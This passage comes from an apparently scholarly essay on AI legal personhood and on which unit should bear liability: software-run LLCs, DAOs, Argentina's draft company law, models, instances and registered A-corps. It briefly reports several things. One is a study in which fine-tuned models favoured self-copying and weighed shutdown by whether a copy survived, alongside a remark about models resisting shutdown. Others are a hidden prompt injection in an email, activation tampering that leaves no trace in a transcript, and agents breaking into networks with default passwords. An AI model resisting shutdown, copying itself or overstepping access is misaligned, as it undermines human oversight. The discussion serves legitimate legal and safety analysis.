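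Banteka concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI. She thinks it prevents courts from granting the status and should make legislators hesitate. Her point about courts is stronger, because a judge who wanted to recognise an AI would find no settled test to apply. But a legislature can create a new kind of legal person without satisfying the conditions judges have used for old ones. Inconsistent precedents are also a poor argument against AI in particular, because they would give equally little support to any other new candidate.

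### An LLC with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, another American law professor, argues that software does not need to be a legal person if it can control one. Since 2014 he has described how to arrange this with a limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business that leaves most of its internal rules to its members. The founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member and signs an operating agreement that requires the LLC to follow a particular program's decisions. She transfers money and the program to the LLC, then resigns. The LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue, and the agreement still requires it to follow the program's decisions.

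The last member's resignation is a problem because, under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC law, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change this rule, since it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement may not change. Matthew Scherer has argued against this reading. The act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what remains of it once the last member has left. In Bayern's second design, two LLCs are each other's only member. The A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues avoids the problem by keeping human owners.

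Lynn LoPucki accepted that Bayern's method worked but thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Unlike a human fraudster, a program will not go to prison or confess to the police. If it has a company, it can open accounts and sign contracts without revealing that nobody is behind it. LoPucki doubted that any government could prevent this, because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving its registration to another.

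In 2021, Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to report the people who own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The exemption makes it harder for the government to find out who controls those companies.

LoPucki's argument is mainly against secrecy. A criminal's AI agent can already steal using an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet, without a company. A company adds respectability, but much less of it if the public register shows that software is in charge and names a human whom the police can question.

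### Organisations run by smart contracts

Some American states have tried such registers. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members hold digital tokens and usually vote with them. Its rules run as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically when certain conditions are met. Most smart contracts are far simpler than an AI agent, but they can also move money without a human approving each payment.

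Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since July 2021. The founders had to identify the smart contracts publicly and could choose management by members or by algorithm. A year later the state dropped the purely algorithmic option, and members now manage the DAO, alone or together with the smart contracts. Someone must be able to update the contracts, and a DAO that takes no action for a year dissolves.

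Tennessee followed in 2022 with a law that allows a smart contract to manage an LLC. This does not conflict with the state's later ban on AI personhood, because the LLC is the legal person and the software only manages it.

Many DAOs never register. One of them, the Ooki DAO, ran a platform for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company bZeroX had built the platform, and in 2021 its founders handed control to the token holders, partly hoping to escape regulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued the DAO in September 2022 and delivered the court papers through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

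Several groups told the court that a DAO was only technology and could not be a defendant. Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the regulator could sue it as an unincorporated association, a category that also covers clubs. The token holders evidently knew about the lawsuit, because they had discussed it in the forum. Nobody defended the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay about $643,000 and shut down its website.

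He did not decide whether individual token holders had to pay. Another case concerned the same organisation under its earlier name, bZx DAO. A thief had tricked one of its developers and taken about 55 million dollars, and customers sued over their losses. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let them argue that the DAO was a general partnership and the token holders were partners. If they were partners, any one of them could owe the entire sum. The ruling was preliminary, but it gives the people behind a DAO a strong reason to register it.

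### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government proposes to let AI agents do all of a company's ordinary work. Existing law requires a company to have persons as members, and El Cronista reports that most types need at least two. The new bill, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would replace a company law from 1972, according to Muñoz (2026) in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The draft, dated 28 May, has 277 articles and offers two ways to do business through software.

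Under article 14, a company of any type is an "automated company" if it runs its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operation. The founders must declare this in the company's articles and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. They do not have to register which model or agents the company uses, so it could switch to another developer's model without telling anyone.

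Articles 258 to 265 create an Argentine version of the DAO. Its founders must register the address of its smart contract and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the code, or an equivalent for other kinds of software. If they replace the code, they have 30 days to register the change. The software must prevent anyone whose identity has not been checked from acquiring tokens. A DAO dissolves if its main program can never run again, or if somebody removes the identity checks.

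The press has understated how many humans an AI-run company would need. Article 1 of Argentina's draft law defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to it, and the draft does not treat AI agents as persons. This contradicts the claim by Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders. A member can be another company, so the nearest human owner may be several companies away. An automated company also needs the organs its legal form requires, such as a board of at least one director for a joint-stock company. However, article 14 does not require a human to supervise the agents.

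The draft is stricter for a DAO, which must have at least one human legal representative to act for it whenever the law requires a human. The DAO also needs a "promoter" to sign its founding document. Stanciuc describes the promoter as human, but the draft requires only a "person", not "human persons" as it does for the representative, so a company could probably be the promoter.

### Who pays beyond the company

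Stanciuc also writes that a human remains "on the hook" for the company's debts. This is true of a DAO's promoter only for a short time. Under article 262, the promoter has unlimited liability for the cost of setting up and registering the DAO. Once registered, the DAO takes over the debts the promoter properly incurred for this purpose, and creditors can no longer claim them from the promoter. The promoter is never liable for harm the software does later.

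After registration, the DAO pays for that harm from its own assets, even if the program acted automatically, and an automated company does the same for damage by its algorithms or agents. Ordinary company law has no such rule of attribution for software. Article 14 does not mention fault, or what happens if an agent exceeds its instructions. It covers the company's "own" systems, so there could be disputes about an agent that the company rents.

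Members lose no more than the contributions they promised, even if the company owes wages or taxes. Article 14 does not require an automated company to hold a minimum sum or buy insurance.

Some people could still have to pay. A DAO's representative is liable for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the articles or instructions. Someone who only lends their name to hide the real owner has unlimited liability once the company's assets run out. If a company's main continuing activity is crime, its members and managers are liable together, except for members who prove they acted in good faith.

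Courts could also pierce the veil under article 3 if someone uses a company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The claimant would not have to prove an intention to defraud or cause harm. This test is more generous to victims than the usual American one, but under the draft judges would have to apply it narrowly and only to the case before them. Owners or controllers who took part in the harmful acts may also be personally liable, depending on their role and what they knew.

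### Supporters and critics in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports his view that there is no reason to expect these companies to be less safe. He may be right about how often they cause accidents, but a victim's chance of compensation also depends on what the company owns and whether anyone else is liable. A company without staff has no careless employee for the victim to sue instead, and no colleague to tell a court what happened.

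Muñoz lists objections about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) says the most delicate legal question is how to attribute intention and liability, and how to prove anything, when no human operates the business. The draft deals with liability for damage but not with intention. If an automated company tells a customer something false, a court may still have to decide whether the company knew it was false. The same problem arose in *Meridian*, but that company had an investment officer whose knowledge could be attributed to it.

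Proof is difficult too. The draft requires a DAO's digital records to show what it owned at any earlier time, but a record of ownership doesn't show why an agent acted. Inspectors would also need a court order to examine parts of the code that are trade secrets.

The senate of Corrientes, a northern province, criticised the bill on other grounds. Its *Resolución Nº 14* defends provincial powers and cites the bill's rules on company registers. A rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies but adds provisions on human responsibility, identifying real owners and protecting outsiders.

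The government's bill stalled after the June hearing, and the ruling party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, specialists gave the committee differing opinions (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). The government then decided to amend the bill. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the main change would concern automated companies, so any final law may differ from the May draft on this point. The draft would take effect 180 days after publication.

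### If the wholesaler were an automated company

Suppose the wholesaler in the supplier's case had registered under article 14 of the May draft, with all 200 purchasing agents in one company. The supplier would sue that company without having to identify the copy that sent the false messages. The wholesaler could not defend itself by saying that no employee knew about them. It might still argue that the supplier must prove carelessness, since the article leaves this open.

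The wholesaler could instead have remained an ordinary company and put each agent into its own automated company with 2,000 euros. The supplier would then have to persuade a judge to pierce the corporate veil. The supplier would not need to prove that the wholesaler meant to cheat anyone, but the wholesaler could argue, as Carlton did about his taxis, that the law allows people to set up companies to limit their liability.

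## The model as the bearer

If the law treated the model as the legal person, the wholesaler could no longer choose whether its 200 purchasing agents were one company or 200. All the agents run on the same weights, so starting another copy or registering another company would not create another defendant.

### The case for one defendant

A model acquires many of its habits before any customer uses it. The developer rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and the model generalises from these examples, though not always as the developer intended. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is fine. If a model has learned a wrong lesson like this, every copy starts out with it.

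Only the developer can fix a fault in the model itself. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retrain it once and replace every copy. The wholesaler can forbid its agents to write about other companies' finances, but the developer's other customers would still have the faulty model. A penalty on the model would put pressure on the developer, whose repair helps everybody.

A register of models could also be short, unlike a register of instances, which would need new entries every second. EU and Californian law already single out the largest models by the computing power used to train them, and few companies can afford to train one.

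### How often models make the same mistake

If faults lie in the weights, copies of a model should make the same mistakes. Most published measurements of shared mistakes compare different models, but they give some idea of how much a common origin matters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For a language model from Meta and a related one that can also process images, the figure was 97 per cent.

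That pair is the closest the study comes to two copies of one model. If exact copies answered the same question differently, the difference would come mainly from randomness in how a model picks its words. But two purchasing agents with different instructions and mail face different questions, and the study did not test how often they would err together.

Models with no common origin also make many of the same mistakes. In a second set of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies made them.

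*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but this comes from older research, so the comparison is rough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

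A little arithmetic shows why using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Suppose two models check a list of false statements and each wrongly accepts 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false statement in 1 per cent of cases. If they always err together, the figure is 10 per cent. In general it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors.

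Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this correlation for 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. With error rates of 10 per cent, the formula gives 4.2 and 3.3 per cent as the shares of false statements that two models would both accept. In the actual tests the shares were 9.8 and 8.9 per cent, a similarly small difference, and a second kind of probe reversed it.

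Drawing the boundary around the weights would therefore group the copies most likely to make the same errors. But a court that grouped systems by shared errors alone might also end up treating the best models from rival companies as one defendant. Shared errors also don't prove shared goals. Two accountants who learned from the same faulty textbook may make the same mistake while working for competitors.

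### Whether a model treats a copy as itself

Making the model the legal person would do more to deter harm if models treated their copies as themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was them. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were yes.

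Hao and Ho then trained the models further on 1,200 short dialogues that discussed what "I" refers to but expressed no preferences or intentions. Models that learned to identify with their weights now called the identical deployment "me" in 70 per cent of answers, while models that learned to identify with a single running process never did.

The fine-tuning also changed what the models chose in imagined scenarios. Those that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74 per cent of answers if an identical deployment would take over, but in only 18 per cent if an unrelated one would. Switching off one copy would therefore hardly penalise such a model, though deleting its weights everywhere might. These models also approved making a copy of themselves in 53 per cent of answers, up from 15 per cent before the fine-tuning. A developer that trained its model to be a coherent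 unit that the law could recognise might also make it more inclined to copy itself.

The models only chose between written options, and Hao and Ho did not test whether they would act on those choices. The results still count against treating the model as a natural unit, because extra training on a few hundred thousand words or fewer can move the boundary. Shutdown experiments do not settle the question either, since a model that resists shutdown may be protecting its weights, its conversation or just its task.

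### One set of weights, millions of users

The same weights may negotiate for both the buyer and the seller in one transaction. This is routine for a popular model, but a solicitor who did it would usually have a conflict of interest.

If the model were the legal person, the law might also attribute too much knowledge to it. In *Meridian*, the court attributed an investment officer's knowledge to his company. A similar rule would attribute to the model whatever any customer had told any copy of it, even though the copies cannot normally read each other's conversations. A court might then find that the model had known a supplier was solvent because the supplier's bank had once mentioned it to a different copy.

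Some acts also involve several models. In the household that Arbel and colleagues imagine, Claude, GPT and Qwen agents all helped configure the network. Making each model a legal person would give the homeowner at least three defendants without settling which one had made the decision.

### Where a model ends

A hash identifies a file of weights exactly, but it changes if a single number in the file changes. If the hash defined the legal person, a developer could avoid a judgment against the model by updating it. A legal rule could treat the updated model as the same person, but it would then need a threshold for how much retraining makes a new one.

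Customers make the problem worse, because one company may fine-tune a model and sell the result to another, which fine-tunes it again. One leaderboard on Hugging Face listed more than 2,000 models by 2025, according to Kim and colleagues. Hao and Ho made 30 new versions from five models for one paper, and plan to publish them all. The short register would cover the big original models but miss most of the models people run.

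It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour where it came from. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were connected. Such a match would make a court suspicious, but it does not show which model came first or whether both derive from a third.

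The argument that one repair reaches every copy fails for models with open weights, and no one who has downloaded the weights can be responsible for the other copies.

### Orders to delete a model

One existing sanction applies to the model itself. Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models built on wrongfully obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must give up their profits. The first order, quoted by the law review site Jotwell, came after Cambridge Analytica had shut down. It required the company to delete "any algorithms or equations" that originated in data it had collected from consumers.

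The order against Everalbum applied to a working business, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had automatically turned on face recognition for most users and had kept people's photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop its own face recognition technology.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information, and required it to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. That wording is one way to decide where a model ends, because it covers every later model that the data helped to produce, even if the hash is different. The order also binds the company's successors, so the company can't avoid it by changing its name.

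Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The deletion seems to have done the company little harm. It told Biometric Update that it had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and released a new model without Ever users' data that September, months before the FTC announced the settlement. It paid no fine, and in September 2022 it announced additional funding under a contract with the US Air Force (Paravision, 2022).

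In earlier cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept their models, according to JOLT Digest. Deletion would be a much heavier penalty for a company with only one large model, because replacing it might take months and a great deal of computing power.

The FTC has since used the remedy more widely. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the company also had to delete any models it had developed with the data. In 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, this time over how the company had used a face recognition system, which had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters.

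On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Lee, 2026), law professor Christina Lee discusses her article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* and objects that deletion was a poor fit for Rite Aid. The main problem was that employees stopped and accused people without good reason, which they could also do without a model. She also argues that deletion can have little effect on the wrongdoer while burdening companies that did nothing wrong, since many unrelated products may depend on one model. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) similarly argues that the remedy would often be disproportionate, citing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example.

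An order may also fail to bind the company that has the model. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC's March 2026 settlement bound OkCupid and its parent company, and neither paid a fine. Clarifai was not accused of anything, but it certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and it told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether any models derived from them survive elsewhere.

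In all these cases the FTC ordered a company to destroy a model, so a regulator can act on a model without making it a legal person. The orders are weaker evidence about deterring an AI, because they were based on what the companies had done rather than how a model had behaved.

### Suing the model behind the purchasing agents

Suppose the law made the model a legal person, and the supplier sued it for the 400,000 euros. The supplier has seen only messages from the wholesaler's mailbox, so it would first have to find out from the wholesaler which model wrote them. The developer could then identify the exact version, if it had kept the file.

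Attribution would be simple if everything a copy did counted as the model's act, but the model would be liable for the wholesaler's careless instructions. Experts could test whether the model or the instructions were at fault by giving the model the same payment record many times under different instructions. If it usually misread the date, the fault would probably lie in the weights, but if it did so only under the wholesaler's instructions, the wholesaler would be the better defendant.

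The model has no money, so a legislature would have to create a fund for it, perhaps through a small charge on every use. Careful customers would then subsidise careless ones, and a shared defect could lead to more claims at once than the fund could pay. The developer would be the obvious representative in court, but it would have a strong incentive to defend its product by blaming the wholesaler. An open model might have no representative.

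A court could order the developer to retrain the model to check such claims before repeating them. This might prevent similar harm to other companies, but the court would need power only over the developer, not over the model. Deleting the model instead would cut off thousands of other customers. If the supplier's own sales agent ran on the same weights, the supplier would be one of those customers, and it would be suing the legal person that negotiates on its behalf.

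The shared weights would be more useful to the supplier as evidence against the wholesaler. The wholesaler might argue that it took reasonable care because the copies checked one another's work. The supplier could answer that a second copy of the same model is a poor check because it is likely to misread the payment date too.

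## The running instance as the bearer

The purchasing agent that sent the false messages had the same weights as the other 199, so the weights alone cannot explain why it wrote to the buyers and the others did not. This supports choosing a narrower legal person than the model. One candidate is the "deployment instance", which can mean either a product that a company has configured for its customers, such as an airline's chatbot, or a single running copy with its own conversation or task.

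### A configured product already has a keeper

Courts have so far treated configured products as part of the companies that offer them, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

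Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that the seller of an AI screening tool had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, Workday, not its software.

If a legislature made the configured product a legal person, the company would still write its instructions, collect its earnings and decide when to withdraw it. The company would have to fund it and hire its lawyer. A penalty would change the product's behaviour only if the company changed the settings. Suing the product would therefore amount to suing the company, unless the law capped what the company owed.

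The arrangement would help when several firms had shaped the product, as with the Law Commission's diagnostic system, because an injured patient could sue a single defendant without working out which firm had made the mistake. But EU product liability law already lets the patient claim from more than one of the firms.

### The case for the single instance

A running instance has a combination of instructions, history and task that other instances usually lack. The instance that wrote to the buyers had read a note saying that the supplier was insolvent. Other instances might also have written to them if they had read the note. The instance made the decision in that one conversation, much as the one clerk who opened a particular letter may make a bank's decision, even though all the clerks had the same training.

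The comparison with a clerk has some legal support. Arbel and colleagues note that American law holds employees personally liable for wrongs they commit at work, even if the employer has to pay too. A penalty on one instance would not affect the developer's other customers, just as suing one clerk does not affect the other clerks.

### What Chalmers thinks we talk to

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of what such an instance is. Chalmers does not assume that language models are conscious. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it believed something. He admits, in a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), that such states are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. A court using this standard would not have to investigate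 consciousness, but quasi-beliefs cannot be enough to make something a defendant, because the vacuum cleaner would then qualify too.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the tests Chalmers applies. The thing we talk to should process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system whose quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are coherent and match the ones it appears to have.

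The model is unsuitable as the legal person because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. The hardware is also unsuitable, because servers in New York, Texas and California may each handle a different message in the same conversation while also handling other people's conversations.

A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs one conversation, regardless of which machines it uses. Chalmers compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, according to *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* Many machines around the world maintain the cart, but the customer has only one. Chalmers thinks even the virtual instance is too narrow, because a service may switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during a conversation. His own answer is the thread, a series of instances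 that each receive the conversation history from the one before.

A court could identify an instance that runs on many machines by its conversation number, much as Amazon can find a shopping cart through the customer's account. The operator could look up the conversation without knowing which chips had run it.

### One defendant, two or none

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing lasts through a conversation with a chatbot. He compares the chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every visit, and where detailed notes do not make the new doctor the same person as the old one. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the doctors have different brains and different lives outside work, while two runs of a model have the same weights and have seen exactly the same text.

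Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, make a similar reply but accept that it does not cover conversations in which different models take turns. They suggest that the chatbot's character exists in the conversation, where the user and one or more models sustain it together. This would make an awkward rule of liability, even if it is a good theory of artificial minds, because a user whom the chatbot had deceived would be partly responsible for the defendant's existence.

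Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how a language model works. As the model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to choose the next one. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 connections to stored results, with 8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens. Some of the stored results resemble plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line.

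If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server usually recomputes the stored results from the transcript and gets almost the same ones. A different model computes its own results and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably brings a new mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. They also take seriously the view that a new mind begins whenever the model's persona changes.

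Suppose the wholesaler's service had switched models after the purchasing copy read the note but before it wrote to the buyers. Chalmers would count one AI, Beckmann and Butlin would count two, and Birch would say that no AI lasted from the reading to the writing. A legislature could avoid this dispute by using the conversation number to define the instance.

However, an expert who had both the weights and the transcript could recreate nearly the same internal state months later and look for evidence of the reasons behind the message.

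### Six difficulties in counting AIs

Arbel and colleagues list six features of AI agents that make them hard to count. The first is that they work in swarms. An instance pricing 5,000 catalogue items may start ten copies of itself and give each one 500 items. If three of the copies invent prices, the customer has at least three defendants to sue over one price list. Arbel and colleagues would prefer to count coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but the ten copies have the same aim and different information, so it is unclear how many bundles they form.

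Models from different companies also work together. A Claude instance might draft an order for steel, a GPT instance might wrongly change the quantity, and a Qwen instance might send it, so none of them placed the order alone. Brand names can also obscure which model is involved, since Amazon's Alexa runs on a version of Claude.

The third difficulty is that an instance can be replaced gradually. Suppose an instance promises a builder on Monday that bricks will arrive by Friday. By Thursday the operator has rewritten its instructions, moved it to a newer model and compressed the conversation into a summary that omits the promise. The conversation never stopped, so the builder cannot say when the instance that made the promise ceased to exist.

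Instances also vary widely in how long they last. One may run for four seconds to check a postcode, while another runs for a month to write accounting software. A duty to register and buy insurance might be reasonable for the month-long instance but would be absurd for the four-second one.

Copying also complicates penalties. Suppose an operator copies an instance halfway through a negotiation so that one copy can try a high offer and the other a low one. Both have a promise of confidentiality in their history, but only one breaks it. Whether a penalty on one copy matters to the other depends partly on whether its goals are "indexical", meaning that they count as achieved only if the agent achieves them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, a copy that wants to close the deal itself loses something when the operator shuts it down,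 but one that only wants the deal closed may lose nothing if the other copy carries on.

Finally, outsiders can observe very little. Two purchasing agents may reject the same supplier, one because the price is too high and the other because a competitor has hidden an instruction in an email, and the supplier sees identical refusals. The "rabbit" example shows that Arbel and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that nobody has much idea what a model's weights mean, but such research requires access to the model's internals, which a claimant rarely has.

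Even a complete transcript can omit something that affects an instance's behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which an AI had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored results for the AI's earlier replies, without changing the text, and the model called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an operator could change an instance's behaviour without leaving a trace in the transcript.

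### Nothing to pay with

Even if a court could pick out the right instance, it would find nothing to collect, because any account the instance used would be in somebody else's name. A conversation in which an instance makes a purchase may also end within minutes, long before the victim finds a lawyer.

When a bank dismisses a clerk, the clerk loses a salary and the bank has to recruit and train a replacement. An operator that deletes an instance can start the same model with the same instructions almost immediately. The operator loses only the context the instance had built up, and a saved transcript restores most of that. If the instance were the only defendant, the operator would have little reason to prevent harm.

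Making the instance an additional defendant could also leave victims worse off. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI still lets a company present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If an instance became a legal person, the company might argue that the instance was mostly at fault. Where courts divide damages by fault, the victim could not collect the instance's share.

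### Adding a memory and a budget

A legislature could try to solve these problems by requiring the wholesaler to let each instance keep notes from one order to the next and own 2,000 euros. A spending limit on the wholesaler's account would not be enough, because the money would still belong to the wholesaler.

Lawmakers would then have to decide what happens to the money when the conversation ends. If the unspent money went back to the wholesaler, the wholesaler could empty the fund by closing the conversation. The law could instead freeze the money until the deadline for claims had passed, which might take years. This might work for an instance that spent a month on one large project. But for most of the time the money was frozen, no instance would be running, and the supposed legal person would consist of a bank account and a transcript.

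Alternatively, the next instance could inherit the notes and the money. This would solve the problem of the instance's short life, but the legal person would no longer be a single instance. Chalmers's thread already continues when a new instance receives the conversation history. If a new conversation begins each morning by reading the previous day's notes, and uses the same credentials and account, the result is an agent entity.

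### Suing the copy that wrote to the buyers

If the law made each instance a legal person, the supplier would first need the wholesaler's logs to identify the one that sent the false messages.

Attribution is easier because that copy certainly sent them, but it was repeating a third copy's mistake about a payment date. A court that judged each instance by the information available to that instance might find the sender careless for not checking the date. It might blame the third copy more, even though that copy never contacted anyone outside the company.

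Even with a budget of 2,000 euros, the sender could pay only half a per cent of the supplier's loss.

The wholesaler would probably choose the instance's lawyer, and would benefit if that lawyer accepted all the blame on the instance's behalf. A court could instead appoint an independent next friend, as Indian courts can for an idol. The next friend could restart the conversation from the transcript and ask the instance whether it wanted to settle. But the restarted copy might not be the defendant, and the wholesaler could restart the conversation several times and report only the answer it liked.

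Sanctioning the instance would also achieve little, because the conversation is over and only the wholesaler can rewrite the instructions that the other copies share. Even if the supplier won its case against the instance, it would still have to sue the wholesaler to recover its 400,000 euros.

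## The registered agent entity as the bearer

Arbel and colleagues want the state to register agent entities as a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which humans would own and AIs would run.

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, like the automated companies in Argentina's bill. It would also have a set of cryptographic keys and an entry in a public register. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, objects that Argentina's bill makes a company pay for harm done by its agents but gives victims no way to find out whose agents harmed them.

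### A master key and many tokens

Unlike the owners of many American LLCs, an A-corp's owners would have to identify themselves, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. Each A-corp would also have a number, because names are easy to confuse. The number could be long, since software can check a long number as easily as a short one.

The owner gives a managing AI the master key. This is a private key, a secret number that software uses to sign messages. The register publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. Web browsers already use a similar check to confirm that a website is genuine.

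With the master key, the manager can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It can also issue tokens, which let other AIs do specified things for a limited time. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the office chat program Slack, where a manager can invite outsiders but a junior employee can only post messages. If someone steals an employee's laptop, the company cancels that employee's access without affecting anyone else's.

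Anything an AI does with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's act. Because the law would recognise only the A-corp, the A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its role, as an employer can when a driver runs a private errand. A court would not have to decide whether the AI that signed on Monday was the same one that signed on Tuesday.

### Following an order through the tokens

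Suppose the wholesaler puts its purchasing agents into an A-corp. The managing AI gives copy 41 a token that lets it order up to 3,000 euros of coffee before Friday. It gives a cheaper model from another company a token that only lets it read price lists.

Copy 41 picks a roaster and sends a signed order for 2,400 euros. The roaster's software checks with the register that the signature is genuine and that the token covers an order of this kind and size. An order for 3,400 euros would fail the check because it exceeds the token's limit. The roaster can therefore be surer of Copy 41's authority than of a human employee's, which may depend on instructions the roaster has never seen.

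Suppose the payment never arrives, because copy 41 promised the same money to another seller. The roaster still has the signed order. The signature identifies the token, and the record of tokens leads to the manager that issued it. The master key leads to the A-corp's entry in the register, and from there to the wholesaler. The roaster can follow this trail even though copy 41 shut down a minute after placing the order.

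The signature does not show why copy 41 made the promise. The cause could be the manager's instructions, a mistaken note or a fault in the model, and only the logs could show which.

Tracing also fails if the agent signs nothing. In Arbel and colleagues' household example, AIs entered other people's networks using default passwords, which requires no A-corp credentials. They write that without its certificate an A-corp has legally done nothing. Taken literally, this would reward a manager for leaving harmful acts unsigned. A statute would need to make an A-corp also responsible for whatever its agents do with its money or computing power. Investigators could then start from the A-corp's signed purchases of computing power, though this would take longer than checking a signature.

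The proposal is also unclear about how easily a victim could learn the owner's name. Ownership would be on the public record, but Arbel and colleagues also compare the credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept without learning the cardholder's name. The bank discloses the name only if a legal process requires it. A victim who cannot persuade the police to investigate would need the public record.

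### Units that form by themselves

Tracing an act to an owner provides only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues claim that A-corps would also provide thick identity, because AIs would sort themselves into units by goal without anyone having to count them.

The argument starts from the "resource constraint thesis". Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it needs resources, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If A-corps are the only lawful way for AIs to hold resources, an AI that manages one has a strong reason to protect its money. It will share full control only with AIs it is confident have the same goals.

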